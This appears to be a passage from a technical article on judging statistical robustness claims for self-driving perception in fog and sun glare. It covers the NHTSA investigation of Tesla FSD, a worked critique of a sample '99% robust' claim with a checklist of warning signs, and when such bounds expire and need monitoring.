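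In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. NHTSA (2026) covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The alleged defect is a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* on CarComplaints.com, investigators found crashes in which the warning came too late, and others in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the agency was examining six more cases.

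TTNews reported at the time that the analysis could lead to a recall. In December 2026, the Chinese motoring outlet 试驾备忘录 still described the inquiry as under way in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), but the article carries a notice that its text is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of the current status.

To calculate a failure rate from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, we would also need the distance those cars drove in fog and glare with FSD switched on. Public crash data may not provide that distance soon. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes, NHTSA filings*, question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records.

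### One claim, taken apart

The supplier supports the invented claim from the start of this section, "99% robust to fog at 95% confidence", with 299 foggy images, none of which produced a steering change above the tolerance. The arithmetic is right, and the problems with the claim all come from what it leaves out.

The 99% is a share of images, not drives, so the claim could be true even if 95% of foggy minutes contained a large steering change.

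The images come from six recorded drives, each through steady fog, so they may amount to only six independent samples. With six samples, the upper limit on the failure rate is 39%, which reduces the claim from "99% robust" to "61% robust".

The test sampled the visibility in its fog formula evenly between 100 m and 1,000 m, so only about 33 of the 299 images have visibility below 200 m. Even if all 33 were independent, they would support a limit no lower than 8.7% for fog that thick. The operator's road often has fog with 50 m visibility, which the test didn't include.

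The tolerance is 5% of full steering lock, or 3.5° on a car with a 70° lock. A constant steering error of that size takes the simulated Tesla to the edge of its lane in 0.9 seconds at 20 mph, according to the bicycle-model calculation used for the lane-keeping certificates.

Tolerances can also be wrong because they ignore the weather. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five object detectors in CARLA as a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph. The detectors passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance. Fog and a low sun reduced their performance most. The study's calculated stopping distance is about 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet, but the test uses the dry distance for every condition, including rain. A system that recognises the sign at 30 m in the rain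 would therefore pass, even though the car could not stop before the sign.

The supplier still has two problems to address. The car now runs a later version of the network, which the developer retrained to fix a fault at junctions, so the result applies to a version no longer in use. The simulator also left out oncoming headlights, moisture on the lens and the edge of a fog bank.

A repaired claim is longer and might read, "In 299 independent simulated drives of one minute, from random positions on route R, with version 4.2 of the network and visibility drawn evenly from 50 m to 500 m, the car never left its lane. The chance that it leaves its lane on such a drive is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The simulator omits oncoming headlights, lens moisture and fog banks." The drives take about five hours in real time. A reviewer could reasonably accept this claim as a reason to begin supervised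 road tests in such fog, but it wouldn't justify driving without supervision.

The same questions apply to most claims of this kind:

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Does the rate count images, manoeuvres or drives? | A percentage with no unit |
| Which images or starting positions did the tester use? | Consecutive frames from a few recordings, or only straight road |
| Which fog? | "Light" and "heavy" with no visibility in metres and no β |
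| Which distribution of strengths? | An even draw that nobody compared with local weather, or one pooled score for several conditions |
| What is the tolerance, and where does it come from? | The same value at every speed and on wet and dry roads, or a value chosen after the results |
| Does the network steer correctly in clear weather? | The test compares the network only with itself |
| Which software version and which camera? | The name of a model family instead of one set of weights |
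| How many tests came before this one? | Only the clean run appears in the report |
| Is the bound sampled or calculated? | The word "guaranteed" next to a confidence level, with no statement of what was random |
| Has anyone compared the network's response with real fog? | The only evidence is that the pictures look right |
| What did the simulator leave out? | An empty list |

### When the bound expires and monitoring takes over

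Any change to the weights invalidates the bound, even a small retraining to fix an unrelated fault or a compression that doesn't change average accuracy. A new camera, crop or exposure setting also invalidates it, because each changes the input images. Any of these changes requires recomputing the bound from scratch.

Other changes need only arithmetic. If the speed rises from 20 to 30 mph, the steering limit from the lane-keeping calculation falls from 0.84° to 0.37°. The network's outputs on the stored images stay the same, so the engineer can compare the existing output changes with the new limit. If the mix of weather changes, the engineer can reweight the existing results for each condition. A new road, however, requires new images. Ghalan and colleagues treat their highway and arterial as separate operational design domains, following ISO 34503, which lists road type and geometry among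 a domain's attributes.

A bound applies only to its declared set of conditions, so a monitor has to detect when the car leaves that set. For example, a bound for visibility above 50 m is useful only if the car can detect when visibility drops below 50 m. For models that reason in language, one proposed alarm is a change in the model's explanation. In heavy fog, about 944 of Alpamayo R1's 1,996 paths (47.3%) shifted by more than 5 m. The explanation changed in 60% of those cases, so the alarm missed about 378. It also went off in roughly 107 of the other 1,052. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the test compares each foggy clip with its clean original, which a car in real fog doesn't have.

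An alarm also needs someone or something to act on it. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit that day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), but it concerns the vehicles' certification, not visibility. A warning to the driver can't be the fallback in such a car, so the system has to slow down or stop by itself.

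Road data can also contradict a bound within the declared set. Suppose the accepted limit is lane departures in 1% of foggy drives, and the fleet records departures in four of its first 100. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of four or more would be only 1.8%. The operator should set a threshold like this before the first drive and suspend driving in fog if the count reaches it.
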